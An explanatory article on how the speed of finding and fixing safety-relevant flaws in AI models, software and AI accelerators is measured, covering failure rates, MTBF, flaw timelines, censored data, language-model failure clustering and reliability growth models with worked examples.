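# How quickly safety-relevant flaws in AI systems and AI chips are found and fixed

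## What does it mean to find and fix a flaw, and how is the speed measured?

AI systems reach users with flaws that testing missed. A flaw can be in the model, in the software that passes requests to the model and returns its answers, or in the accelerators, which are chips built for AI arithmetic. Until someone notices the flaw, traces it and repairs it, people live with its effects. Most methods for timing this process come from two older fields, reliability engineering and computer security. Reliability engineering studies how often things break in use. According to *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards agency NIST, the field's methods began with nineteenth-century insurers who needed to set profitable rates for insuring ships and lives. Computer security measures how long a weakness stays open to attackers. The two fields sometimes use the same word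 for different things, which causes much of the confusion over how fast flaws get fixed.

### Faults, failures and safety

A fault is a defect in code, a model or a chip that can cause a failure. A failure occurs when the system does something it should not or does not do something it should. When Air Canada's chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares, the wrong answer was the failure, and the fault was whatever in the model or its source material produced it. One fault can cause thousands of failures, or none. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until it produces an error, meaning a wrong state inside the system, and active once it does. They add that many errors never reach the part of the system that users can see. A fault can therefore be present, and even active, for a long time before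 it causes a failure that anyone could report.

Other standards define the same terms differently. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns that "failure," "error" and "fault" have no consistent meaning across domains. She adopts definitions from an international software vocabulary, in which a fault is the manifestation of an error, and an error can be a human mistake. Avižienis and colleagues instead define a fault as the cause of an error. In both schemes a fault can lead to a failure, and the terms "fault" and "failure" are enough for most questions about speed.

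Here, "flaw" means a fault or weakness that matters for safety or security. Khlaaf distinguishes the two by the direction of the harm. Safety work aims to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security work aims to stop the surroundings, often an adversary, from harming the system. A flaw is safety-relevant when it could cause a failure that hurts people, property or the environment, or when it gives an attacker a way to cause such harm. A misaligned button on a chat page is a fault, but it isn't safety-relevant.

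A system can meet its specification and still be unsafe. Khlaaf gives the example of an automated car that must be in the correct lane before a turn. The car can do this and still force another driver to brake hard, so it needs a separate safety requirement that limits how sharply its lane changes may make others react. AI systems raise many such cases, and engineers must decide which to count as failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) would count an unauthorized action or a privacy breach as a failure even if the task came out right, and would count a model's refusal to guess when it lacks information as a success. Two teams with different rules will record different numbers of failures for the same behavior.

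Pan and colleagues approximate risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. They note that most failures of AI agents (systems that take actions with software tools) are benign, while some are catastrophic. A fall in the total number of failures may therefore reduce risk very little if the rare catastrophic ones remain.

### Exposure, failure intensity and MTBF

How often a system fails depends on how much it runs. Exposure is the amount of use or testing in which failures could have occurred. It is measured in units that suit the system, such as chip-hours for accelerators, miles for cars, requests for a chatbot, or hours of effort for people hired to break a model's safeguards. Failure intensity is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure at a given moment. If M(t) is the expected number of failures up to exposure t, the intensity is the slope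 of M at t. It can fall as engineers remove faults and rise as parts wear out. NIST calls this quantity the "repair rate", though it doesn't measure how long a repair takes.

The mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average exposure between one failure and the next. The usual estimate is total time on test divided by the number of failures, as the National Research Council's *Reliability Metrics* (2015) describes for US defense testing. In an invented example, ten servers run for 500 hours each and fail four times in total, so the exposure is 5,000 hours and the MTBF is 1,250 hours. If the failure intensity is constant, it is the inverse of the MTBF, or 0.8 failures per thousand hours.

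The standard model of random failures is the Poisson process. It assumes that the numbers of failures in separate stretches of exposure are independent. If the intensity λ is constant, the expected number of failures over exposure T is λT. A more general version lets λ change as exposure accumulates, to account for repair and wear.

A server's MTBF, such as 1,250 hours, depends on the conditions and stresses of the period in which someone measured it, so the National Research Council holds that no system has a single true MTBF. The mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use is its operational profile, and a test that departs from it can make the system look more or less reliable than it is in real use. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth Models* (2015) describes a system that engineers test in the cold, repair, and then test in the heat. Its reliability may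 appear to drop although it now has fewer ways to fail. A chatbot goes through a similar change in conditions when it is tested on polite questions in English and then released worldwide.

Rates are also hard to estimate from few failures, which makes very reliable systems the hardest to measure. NIST points out that the precision of an estimated rate improves only with the square root of the number of failures seen, so a test in which 5 out of 10 units fail provides more information than one in which 2 out of 1,000 do. For the four server failures above, the random error is about half of the estimate.

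Calculating a failure rate requires a measure of exposure, such as miles driven, as well as a count of failures. Pan and colleagues compared four companies that tested self-driving cars on California roads between December 2017 and November 2019. They used disengagements, the occasions on which a car left autonomous mode, most of which are nothing like a crash. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the lowest rate, 0.083 per thousand miles. Zoox had 58 at roughly seven times that rate, so ranking the companies by count would have put them in the wrong order. Most collections of AI incidents don't record mileage or any equivalent, so they can show what kinds of failure happen but not how often.

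The same caution applies to reports of flaws, because their number depends partly on how much effort people put into looking. In an invented example, a developer pays for 100 hours of testing one month and receives 10 reports, then pays for 200 hours the next month and receives 15. The count rises by half, but the number of reports per hour falls by a quarter. A headline saying that the model is "getting worse" would be the opposite of the truth, or at least unsupported.

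The number of reports also depends on whether people who find flaws know where to report them. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on flaw reporting, found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to submit a report, and that organizations that receive reports do not pass them on to others by default. A developer with a well-publicized reporting form may therefore receive more reports than a rival with worse products and a little-known email address for reports. Several people may also report the same flaw, which inflates the count.

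### The dates in a flaw's life

Measuring how quickly a flaw is fixed requires a start date and an end date. The possible dates are when someone introduces the flaw, when it first has an effect, when someone able to act detects it, when someone reports it to the system's maintainers, when the maintainers finish a repair, and when the repair is in use everywhere. If the maintainers mitigate the flaw before repairing it, meaning they limit the harm while the fault remains, that date can be used too.

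An invented example shows how far apart these can be. On day 0 a developer updates a model and introduces a fault. The first harmful answer appears on day 10. On day 40 an employee notices a pattern in the complaints, and on day 42 she reports it to the team responsible. On day 43 the team acknowledges the report and switches on a filter that blocks most of the harmful answers. A retrained model is ready on day 60. The last customer running the old version on its own servers replaces it on day 90.

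| Statistic | Starts at | Ends at | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | First effect | Detection | 30 days |
| Vendor response time | Report | Acknowledgment | 1 day |
| Time to mitigation | Report | Temporary mitigation | 1 day |
| Time to patch | Report | Repair available | 18 days |
| Total time to patch | Detection | Repair available | 20 days |
| Time to fix | Report | Repair in use | 48 days |
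| "Time of exposure" in the security sense | Repair available | Repair in use | 30 days |

Detection lag and time to fix are the two measures that matter most to the people affected, because they cover the periods before and after someone able to act learns of the flaw. Four of the remaining rows come from a security framework called Vulnerability Timeline and Exposure Metrics, which *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) summarizes. The framework lists nine dates, including when an exploit (a working method of attack) is published and when a third party's fix arrives. Its "time of exposure" means the wait between a fix's release and its installation, not an amount of use. The framework's creators tried it on vulnerabilities whose dates they knew first-hand and observed that vendors seldom publish such dates.

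In the invented case, a spokesman could truthfully say that the company dealt with the problem in 1 day, 18 days or 48 days. Comparing one company's 1-day figure with another's 48-day figure would be worthless, and people who publish such figures do not always state which interval they measured. The technical literature has the same problem. *A Survey of Linguistic Structures for Application-level Fault-Tolerance* (2015) defines "fault latency" in a single sentence as either the time from a fault's occurrence to the resulting error or the time from its occurrence to its removal.

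The word "fixed" is equally imprecise. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (2011) traced security patches through the Firefox browser project. After other developers had reviewed a patch, it went into the main body of code, then into the branches from which Mozilla made releases, and finally into an update for users. The public announcement usually came with the update but sometimes came weeks later, once most users had installed it. Any of these dates could count as the date of the fix. The gap was smaller for a vulnerability in the mail server Apache James, which *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) examined. The repaired version appeared in one software repository on October 19, 2017 and in another on October 20.

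Measuring from public disclosure is especially misleading. In the same paper's sample of 312 vulnerabilities, a fix preceded disclosure in about 86% of cases and followed it in 6%, while 2% had no fix. For the 86%, the time from disclosure to fix is zero or negative, which doesn't show how long the vendor had known about the flaw. Vendors and coordinators often delay an announcement until the fix is ready, so the disclosure date itself depends on how long the fix takes. *On the Threat of npm Vulnerable Dependencies in Node.js Applications* (2020) describes such a rule at npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. If the maintainers supplied a fix within 45 days, npm published the vulnerability together with the repaired version. Some npm records show a fix dated before the report, which can happen when a maintainer corrects a bug without recognizing it as a security problem. Including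 these records in an average without checking them would count them as exceptionally quick responses.

### Flaws that are still open

Even with accurate records, a flaw that is still open has no fix date. Statisticians call a measurement censored when observation ends before the event happens. In NIST's basic example, engineers run a set of units for a fixed time and some fail. For the rest, they know only that the time to failure is longer than the test. Similarly, an open flaw's time to fix is known only to be at least its current age.

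Leaving out flaws that are still open makes repair look faster than it is. In another invented example, a developer receives reports of six flaws. Four are fixed after 3, 5, 10 and 20 days, and two are still open after 60 and 90 days. The mean for the four fixed flaws is 9.5 days, but a third of all the flaws have waited at least 60 days. If both open flaws were fixed today, the mean for all six would be about 31 days. The final mean will be higher, because those two flaws are still open.

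The simplest of the better ways to use these six records is to report the share of flaws closed by each age, which is half within 10 days and two-thirds within 20. Those shares stay correct however long the last two flaws take to close. (The Kaplan–Meier method extends this to flaws that are still open when their records end, at different ages.) Another way is to divide the total waiting time by the number of closures, as for MTBF. The flaws have waited 188 days in total and four have closed, so the estimated mean time to close is 47 days. This assumes that an open flaw is as likely to close on its ninetieth day as on its third, which looks doubtful here because nothing has closed after day 20. The two open flaws may be harder to repair, or no one may be working on them.

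The problem is worse for detection lag because undiscovered flaws, unlike open ones, are not on any list, so no one can say how many are missing from the average. A model released three months ago cannot yet have a recorded detection lag of more than three months, so new systems will tend to show short lags however good the monitoring is. The date of first effect is often uncertain too. If an operator checks its machines monthly and one fails a check that it passed the month before, the fault began to show at some point between the two checks, and the operator can only give the lag as a range.

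## How do software, hardware and AI models fail differently?

How long a fault stays hidden depends largely on its type. A damaged connection inside one chip affects one machine, while a mistake in a program affects everyone who runs it. Weaknesses in trained models resemble programming mistakes in some respects but are much harder to correct. The table compares four types of fault in AI systems.

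| Fault | Who has it | What triggers it | Does it change with age? | What a repair does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software fault | Every copy of that version | Particular inputs, stored data or timing | No, unless the code or its use changes | One correction removes it from every copy that installs the update |
| Manufacturing or wear defect | One chip | Heat, certain calculations or nothing anyone can identify | Yes, it can appear or worsen | A new chip fixes one machine |
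| Chip design error | Every chip of that version | Particular operations or conditions | No | Software may avoid the trigger, but the error stays in the silicon |
| Weakness in a trained model | Every copy of that model | Certain kinds of input, with some probability | No, unless the model or its use changes | Retraining makes the failure less likely and may alter other answers |

Littlewood and Strigini's *Software Reliability and Dependability* describes software as "pure design". A program has no parts that can arrive damaged, so its failures always come from human design mistakes. The paper adds that, until recently, hardware failures were mainly random physical breakdowns. Chip design errors, which chip makers document as errata, behave like software faults because every unit contains the same human mistake. Engineers can sometimes write software to work around these errors, but they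 can't change the silicon in chips that customers already own.

Reliability engineers call failures caused by design faults "systematic". A program that fails once on a given input will fail on it every time until someone removes the fault, where "input" includes the program's stored data and the timing of events. Software failures are still unpredictable in practice because, as Littlewood and Strigini explain, nobody knows which inputs users will send next or which untried inputs would cause a failure. The mathematics of failure rates therefore applies to software as much as to hardware.

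Physical defects are less consistent. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes hard failures from transient ones, which happen only when some signal exceeds a threshold. It lists aging, temperature and manufacturing variation among the causes of failure in AI hardware. A chip with an intermittent defect could give a wrong result one day and pass a test the next, so passing one test doesn't show that the chip is free of defects.

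### Ten bad chips and one bad line of code

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 accelerators, ten of which are defective. Finding one bad chip doesn't show which others are bad, so technicians must find and replace each one separately. If the operator buys another 10,000 chips of the same quality, it can expect ten more defective ones.

The operator's software has a single fault, which causes one failure per million requests. At ten million requests a day, users see ten failures a day, which can occur on any of the machines. One fix stops all of these failures once it is installed on every copy of the software. Adding machines doesn't add faults to the software, but it may let the service handle more requests and so produce more failures.

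Heavy use also reveals a shared fault sooner. If a fault causes one failure per million requests on average, an operator handling ten million requests a day will see the first failure after an average of 2.4 hours. A small company that handles 1,000 requests a day with the same program would wait about 1,000 days, or nearly three years. It doesn't have to wait that long if the large operator reports the fault and the vendor sends everyone the fix. Owners of defective chips can't help one another in this way, because finding the large operator's ten bad chips doesn't show which of the small company's chips are bad.

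Physical defects and design errors also need different tests. An operator can run the same calculation on two chips and compare the results, which may differ if one chip is defective. This comparison does not reveal design errors, because two chips with the same flawed design will make the same mistake, as will two copies of a faulty program. Writing a second program from scratch helps to a degree, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers cannot assume that differently designed programs fail independently.

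### The bathtub curve

Engineers often plot hardware's failure rate against its age as a bathtub-shaped curve. Cohen's *The Software Bathtub Curve* describes its three phases. The rate starts high and falls quickly as people remove defective components and fix assembly and installation problems. It then stays low and roughly constant, with failures occurring at random. Finally, it rises as components near the end of their working lives.

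The failure rate falls early on because defective chips fail and drop out, even though no individual chip becomes more reliable. Suppose that each of the ten defective accelerators has a 10% chance of failing in any month, and each of the 9,990 sound ones has a 0.01% chance. The operator can expect about two failures in the first month, one from each group. By the start of the thirteenth month, only about three of the defective chips are still running, and the expected number of failures has dropped to 1.3 a month. Burn-in means running new hardware under stress to try to force these early failures before deployment. Operators can check how well the curve fits their own GPUs by recording the ages at which they become faulty.

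Software has no equivalent of the final climb. The National Research Council's *Software Reliability Growth* (2015) states that software doesn't suffer wear-out, fatigue or other degradation. A program that someone wrote in 1984 will do what it did then, if it gets the same inputs on the same kind of machine. (A program that runs for months without a restart can slow down as errors build up in memory, and telephone companies have rebooted switching software for this reason. The restart restores it, which no restart could do for a worn part.)

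Software's failure rate can go up when people change the code. The National Research Council notes that corrections sometimes introduce new defects, so reliability doesn't always improve steadily during development. The UK nuclear industry is especially strict about changes. According to Littlewood and Strigini, it treats even a slightly altered program as a new one, and developers have to show again that it is reliable.

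A change in use can have the same effect even if nobody changes the code. Programs with the "Y2K bug" stored years as two digits and worked for decades, but risked failing when the year 2000 arrived. Chillarege and Bassin (1995), in *Software Triggers as a Function of Time*, studied the faults that customers met in a large operating system during its first two years on the market. They found that the mix of events that turned those faults into failures changed with time after release. Developers train AI systems for a certain operating environment, and Hong and colleagues warn that a system is likely to make errors if that environment changes. For example, a chatbot that worked well at first may do worse once its users start asking about different things.

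### Why most software faults are rare

Software faults also vary widely in how often they cause failures. Edward Adams of IBM measured this in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). According to *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990), he examined every failure report for nine of IBM's most widely used products over several years and traced each failure to its origin. Cobb and Mills sort his data by how long customers used a product, on average, before a given fault caused a failure. The table gives the averages for the nine products.

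| Average years of use per failure | Share of faults | Share of failures a typical user would see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

A third of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use, while the most failure-prone did so about every 19 months, a more than 3,000-fold difference. The two groups of faults that caused failures least often made up 61.6% of all faults but caused only 2.9% of failures, while the two that caused them most often made up 1.4% of faults and caused 53.7% of failures. Cobb and Mills found that this pattern varied strikingly little among products, which included an operating system and a Cobol compiler. In every product, between 31% and 35% of the faults were in the group that caused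 failures least often.

The years in the table are total years of use across all customers. If 5,000 customers each run a product for a year, a fault in the top row will cause about one failure among them. Customers can therefore regularly report a fault that is almost impossible to find in a laboratory.

Because these rates are unequal, early fixes help most. Faults that cause frequent failures are found first, and the faults that remain are mostly ones that few users will ever meet. Suppose that failures arrive at random at the rates in the table, and that engineers remove each fault, without adding another, as soon as it causes its first failure. After 50 years of combined use, they would have found only about 13% of the faults but reduced the failure intensity by 82%. After 500 years, they would have found about 42% of the faults and reduced the intensity by 96%.

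Adams found that most of the benefit of installing fixes before customers had any trouble came from removing a relatively small number of high-rate defects that appeared early in a product's life. Once a product had seen some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer did better to leave most newly found defects alone until one caused a problem, partly because a fix could introduce new faults. Cobb and Mills go further and report that Adams traced most failures to earlier attempts to fix other failures. If a fault would strike one customer once in 5,000 years, even a small chance of a bad fix can outweigh the benefit of removing it.

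That advice applies poorly to security. Adams's rates reflect customers' ordinary work, but an attacker deliberately looks for the rare input that causes a failure and can then use it repeatedly. The advice is also weak where a rare failure could be catastrophic, because the table counts failures regardless of the harm they do.

The data have limits even for ordinary reliability. They come from IBM software more than forty years old and leave out faults that no customer had yet met, so the real proportion of very rare faults was probably even higher. Cobb and Mills were also promoting Cleanroom, a development method that tests software on inputs drawn at random in proportion to their expected use. From Adams's figures, they calculated that the next fix found this way would raise the mean time to failure 21 times as much as the next fix found by tests that aim to cover every path through the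 program. The reasoning is sound if testers know how people will use the product, but if they guess wrong, the method will concentrate on the wrong faults.

*A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes that a few faults have high failure rates and many have low ones, with the rates forming a geometric sequence. It cites a NASA study that documented such a sequence.

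Fenton's *Software Metrics* reports that in two releases of a major commercial system, almost all the faults found before release were in modules that showed almost no faults in operation. Many engineers had expected the modules with the most faults before release to have the most afterwards too. Fenton suggests that the modules with many recorded faults may have been tested more thoroughly, but he had no data on testing effort to confirm this. Whatever the reason, a large number of faults found before release is poor evidence that users will have trouble.

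### Do language models fail on particular inputs?

A weakness in a language model resembles a software fault in that every copy of the model shares it, because every copy has the same parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its answers. If the resemblance goes further, the model's failures should recur on particular inputs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, tested this by varying the names and numbers in nine school arithmetic word problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. Three small models answered each version between 16 and 40 times. The researchers drew repeatedly from these answers and counted a failure when the majority vote was wrong or tied.

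In some cases, a single value accounted for most of a model's failures on a problem. One problem concerns a woman who makes coffee with teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct had 86% of its failures on this problem when the figure for water was 1. It tended to convert cups into teaspoons, which the problem didn't require. Another problem asks how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. On this one, gpt-oss-20b-low had 82% of its failures when the blue fraction was 2/7. It repeatedly got the multiplication wrong, and in one example it calculated two-sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had 81% of its failures on a third problem when an area was 35, and it had trouble multiplying 35 by 43.

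These failures look very much like software faults, even in having a specific trigger, but they are the clearest cases. Kim and colleagues scored 17 combinations of model and problem on how unevenly the failures fell across the possible values of a detail in the problem. A score of 0 means the failures were spread perfectly evenly, and a score near 1 means they fell almost entirely on a few values. On the most uneven detail of each problem, six combinations scored 0.9 or more, but one scored only 0.21. Combinations with too few failures to measure were left out. The models therefore often failed systematically, but to varying degrees. The experiment used small models doing sums and did not test whether large models' harmful answers cluster in the same way.

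Where failures cluster, testers can find them faster. Kim and colleagues first sampled problems evenly, then shifted their sampling toward the values that had produced failures. They corrected for this bias when they calculated the overall failure rate. In the best case, the method needed 156 times fewer model runs than even sampling for an equally precise estimate. It needs a few failures to start from, so it helps less with a weakness that has not yet produced a failure.

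### Where the likeness breaks down

The majority vote in this experiment hides much of what makes a language model different from an ordinary program. Models commonly choose each piece of an answer at random from a set of likely continuations, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A question that a model gets wrong one time in five will nearly always pass a majority vote of 16 answers. Kim and colleagues found that failures became more concentrated as they increased the number of votes, which filtered out occasional errors and left persistent ones. Chatbot users usually get a single answer to each question, so they encounter both kinds of error.

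Because of this randomness, each input has, for practical purposes, a probability of failure somewhere between 0 and 1, while in a conventional program that probability is usually either 0 or 1. Testers could treat the randomness as another input and fix it along with the question, which would make the model behave much more like a conventional program. But users don't control the random choices, and a weakness that appears under only some of them is still a weakness.

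This makes a weakness harder to find and harder to confirm as fixed. Suppose a certain prompt produces a harmful answer 5% of the time. A tester who tries it once will miss the problem 19 times out of 20, and she needs about 60 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the developer then retrains the model and she gets ten harmless answers in a row, that is weak evidence of a fix, because she had a 60% chance of the same result even if the retraining did nothing. For a conventional fault with a known triggering input, she could often confirm the repair by running that input once.

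Repairing a model is also less precise than repairing software. A programmer who finds a faulty line can change it and read the surrounding code to see what else depends on it, although Adams's fixes show that this doesn't always prevent new faults. In gpt-oss-20b-low, no single line causes the model to mishandle 2/7. Retraining adjusts parameters that the model also uses for other questions, so it can change unrelated answers, and the developer cannot list those answers in advance. Retraining may also correct the examples in the training data without correcting the same weakness in differently worded questions. A filter outside the model avoids the first problem because it leaves the parameters unchanged, but it may also miss reworded questions.

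A developer who retrains a model therefore has to repeat old tests as well as run new ones, and run each many times. Under the UK nuclear industry's rule, the retrained model would count as new, and its predecessor's years of good service would not count in its favor. A company that updates its model every few weeks would have to establish a low failure rate from the testing and use it could fit between updates.

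## How do learning-curve models forecast the flaws still to be found?

Before a release, developers can use learning-curve models to estimate how many faults testers have missed, based on the timing of past failures. If engineers repair each fault as it appears, failures usually come further apart. Engineers can fit a formula to these widening gaps to forecast how many more failures to expect and how much more testing they need to reach a target. However, several formulas can fit the same failures and give very different forecasts.

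### Duane's straight line

Reliability growth modeling began with aircraft equipment, according to the National Research Council. In 1964 J. T. Duane of General Electric plotted the running total of failures in several development programs against the total hours of testing, using logarithmic scales on both axes. The points fell roughly on a straight line, which means that total failures grew roughly as a fixed power of testing time. If the power is 0.5, for example, four times as much testing produces twice as many failures.

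Engineers still draw these graphs. As NIST's *Duane plots* explains, they estimate the MTBF at each failure by dividing the test time so far by the number of failures so far, then plot the estimates against test time. The steepness of the line is called the growth slope. NIST's rule of thumb is that almost all test-and-repair programs have slopes between 0.3, which is barely effective, and 0.6, which is close to the best anyone achieves. Ten times as much testing doubles the MTBF at a slope of 0.3 and quadruples it at 0.6. Even a very good program therefore needs far more testing for each doubling of the MTBF than for the one before.

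Duane's line describes a pattern but makes no allowance for chance. In 1974 Crow supplied a statistical version, a Poisson process with a changing intensity. The expected number of failures by time t is

N(t) = λt^β

and the failure intensity is

λβt^(β−1).

The intensity is constant and equal to λ if β is 1, falls if β is below 1 (reliability growth), and rises if β is above 1. Duane's growth slope is 1 − β. NIST uses β for the growth slope itself, so a reader comparing figures has to check which definition each source uses. The US Army's reliability analysts popularized Crow's model, and it became the usual choice in American defense programs.

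### A forecast from seven failures

Engineers estimate λ and β from the failure times. Suppose that they stop testing at time T, after n failures at times t₁, t₂ and so on up to tₙ. The estimates are

β = n / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

λ = n / T^β

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σ means adding up the results for all n failures. These are the maximum likelihood estimates, the values under which the observed failure times would have been most probable. They follow from the general likelihood formula in Hong and colleagues. For Crow's model, its logarithm is n ln λ + n ln β + (β − 1) Σ ln tᵢ − λT^β. At the maximum, a small change in λ makes no difference, which requires λT^β = n. The same condition for β gives n/β = Σ ln(T/tᵢ).

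β depends on how early in the test the failures occur. If they are spread evenly throughout the test, ln(T/tᵢ) averages about 1, so β is near 1 and there is no reliability growth. ln(T/tᵢ) is larger for earlier failures, so β is lower when most failures occur near the start.

In an invented example, engineers run a new program for 1,000 hours and repair each fault when it causes a failure. The failures come at 5, 20, 55, 130, 260, 480 and 800 hours. The natural logarithms of 1,000 divided by each failure time add up to 16.46, so β is 7 divided by 16.46, or about 0.43, and λ is about 0.37.

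The mean time between failures at the end of the test is the inverse of the failure intensity at that point, which simplifies to T/(nβ), or about 336 hours. The plain average over the whole test is 143 hours, because it includes the early failures, whose causes the engineers have since removed.

If the engineers keep testing and repairing, they can expect N(2,000) − N(1,000), or about 2.4 failures, in the next 1,000 hours. If they stop making repairs and release the program, the intensity stays at its current level in the model, and they can expect about 3.0 failures. These are averages, and the actual number could easily be anywhere from zero to five.

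The mean time between failures (MTBF) grows in proportion to t^(1−β), where t is the total testing time. If the trend holds, the MTBF will reach 1,000 hours after about 6,700 total hours of testing, so the engineers need to test for about 5,700 more hours.

Seven failures are little evidence for such a forecast. NIST's *Power law (Duane) model* recommends correcting for bias by using n − 1 instead of n in the formula for β. This lowers β to 0.36 and raises the final MTBF to 392 hours, with an 80% confidence interval from about 170 to 777 hours. The MTBF would then reach the 1,000-hour target after about 4,400 hours of testing instead of 6,700. Even the wide confidence interval covers only chance variation and assumes that Crow's formula is right.

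The formula can't be exactly right, because when β is below 1, the intensity at the very start of a test is infinite. The National Research Council also objects that reliability rises smoothly in the model, even while nobody is changing the design, whereas real systems improve in steps when engineers make repairs. A newer defense model gives each type of failure its own rate and lowers that rate when engineers correct the cause. It also allows for problems that engineers leave alone because a correction would cost too much. But someone has to estimate how much of each problem a typical repair removes, using expert judgment or data from earlier projects, so the forecast is partly subjective.

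### What the software models assume

Software engineers have developed many models of their own, which differ mainly in their assumptions about the remaining faults. *Reliability Models* (Tian, 2023), a set of university lecture slides, gives the formulas for four of the best known.

| Model | Formula | Assumption about faults |
|---|---|---|
| Jelinski–Moranda | Failure rate before failure i = φ(N − i + 1) | There are N faults, all equally likely to cause a failure |
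| Goel–Okumoto | N(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)) | The expected total is a finite number, a |
| Musa–Okumoto | N(t) = (1/θ) ln(1 + λ₀θt) | There is no final total, but failures become steadily rarer |
| Littlewood–Verrall | Each failure rate is a random draw from a distribution that shifts downward | Faults are unequal and repairs may go wrong |

In the Jelinski–Moranda model, every repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount, φ. If a program has ten faults and φ is 0.001 per hour, the failure rate starts at 0.010 per hour, drops to 0.009 after the first repair and reaches zero after the tenth. Adams's IBM data show that it is unrealistic to assume every fault contributes equally to the failure rate.

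Goel–Okumoto is a smooth version of the same idea. The parameter a is the expected total number of faults, and b sets how fast testers find them. If b is 0.001 per hour, testers find half the faults in about 693 hours, half of the remainder in the next 693 hours, and so on. The failure intensity after t hours is abe^(−bt), which shrinks toward zero.

Under Musa–Okumoto, the failure intensity starts at λ₀ and falls by the same proportion with each expected failure. If θ is 0.05, each one lowers the intensity by about 5%. Early repairs therefore help most, as they do when fault rates are unequal. The expected number of failures rises without limit, which implies infinitely many faults. No program has infinitely many, but Wood (1996) argues in *Software Reliability Growth Models* that the assumption can be close enough in practice, because developers rewrite a program before anyone has found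 all its faults.

The Littlewood–Verrall model treats both the waiting time before each failure and the underlying failure rate as random, to allow for luck in testing and in repair. The average failure rate falls as repairs accumulate, but a single repair can lower the rate a lot, lower it a little or raise it.

According to Tian, most of these models also assume that each fault is removed immediately, that repairs add no new faults, and that testing resembles real use. AI systems may break another common assumption, that enough testing and repair will bring the failure rate to zero. Hong and colleagues point out that an AI algorithm may have errors that nobody can remove. They describe a 1990 proposal by Bastani and Chen that adds a failure rate that falls with repair to one that stays constant.

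### One past and four futures

The choice of model matters a great deal when there are few failures to go on. The table shows what happens if the engineers in the invented example fit other models to their seven failures, again by maximum likelihood. (Littlewood–Verrall is missing because it has more parameters, and seven failures are too few to estimate them well.)

| Model | Expected failures in the next 1,000 hours | MTBF after 1,000 hours of testing |
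|---|---|---|
| Crow | 2.4 | 336 hours |
| Musa–Okumoto | 1.2 | 600 hours |
| Goel–Okumoto | 0.2 | 1,400 hours |
| Jelinski–Moranda | 0 | No more failures |

All four models fit the past fairly well, and each curve stays less than two failures from the actual count throughout the 1,000 hours. But they explain the lengthening gaps between failures differently. Under Goel–Okumoto, the gaps lengthen because the faults are running out. Its best estimate of the total is 7.2, which leaves an expected 0.2 faults to find. The best Jelinski–Moranda fit has exactly seven faults, all already repaired. Crow's model and Musa–Okumoto set no limit on the number of faults, and the gaps lengthen because the remaining faults cause failures less often.

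More testing would help to separate these explanations. Even one failure in the next 1,000 hours would rule out the seven-fault fit, and two or more would cast serious doubt on the Goel–Okumoto fit, which gives that result a probability of only about 2%. A run with no failures would be less informative, because its probability is 82% under Goel–Okumoto but still 31% under Musa–Okumoto and 9% under Crow's model. The engineers would need the answer before the release, so they would have to delay the release to do the extra testing.

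### How the forecasts fared at Tandem

Wood, who worked at Tandem Computers, had the rare chance to check learning-curve forecasts against later results. He applied the models to parts of four software releases, using the faults found by the end of testing to predict how many remained. He then compared each prediction with the number found in the first year after release. He counted only serious faults, because testers seldom reported minor ones. To protect confidential data, he scaled all the figures so that the first release had 100 faults in 10,000 hours of testing.

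| Release | Found in testing | Predicted to remain | Found in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 | 120 | 64 | 8 |
| 3 | 61 | 23 | 20 |
| 4 | 42 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 combined | 181 | 33 | 28 |

Three of the four separate forecasts, all made with the Goel–Okumoto model, were very close, but the forecast for Release 2 was eight times too high. Very few customers used that release, a preliminary version of Release 3, so its remaining faults had few chances to cause failures.

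Wood then treated Releases 2 and 3 as a single product that gained new code partway through testing, and this combined forecast was much more accurate. For Release 4, he added the test hours of other groups that had reported many of its faults. Wood writes that his team made such changes during testing, when the differences between releases were already clear, and not in hindsight. But he also says the team examined Release 2 in detail because its forecast was so far off, which sounds more like hindsight. He acknowledges that no single method worked for every release. A company using these models for the first time wouldn't know which adjustments to make.

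The forecast also depended on the formula. Wood fitted nine models to the same 100 faults from Release 1, which eventually had 134. At the end of testing, Goel–Okumoto gave a total of 133 and Musa–Okumoto about 160. An S-shaped variant of Goel–Okumoto, which assumes that testers find faults slowly at first, gave 102. Halfway through the test, this variant had forecast a total of 71, although testers had already found 75. The highest forecast, 462, came from a model called Pareto.

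The Pareto model assumes that faults have different failure rates and that testers find the most failure-prone ones first. Goel–Okumoto assumes that all faults have the same failure rate. Adams's data support Pareto's assumption much better, yet Pareto gave the worst forecast and Goel–Okumoto the best. The comparison may be unfair to Pareto, because the total of 134 includes only faults found by the end of the first year. If Release 1 also contained hundreds of faults that would each cause a failure once in thousands of years, Tandem would not have known about them.

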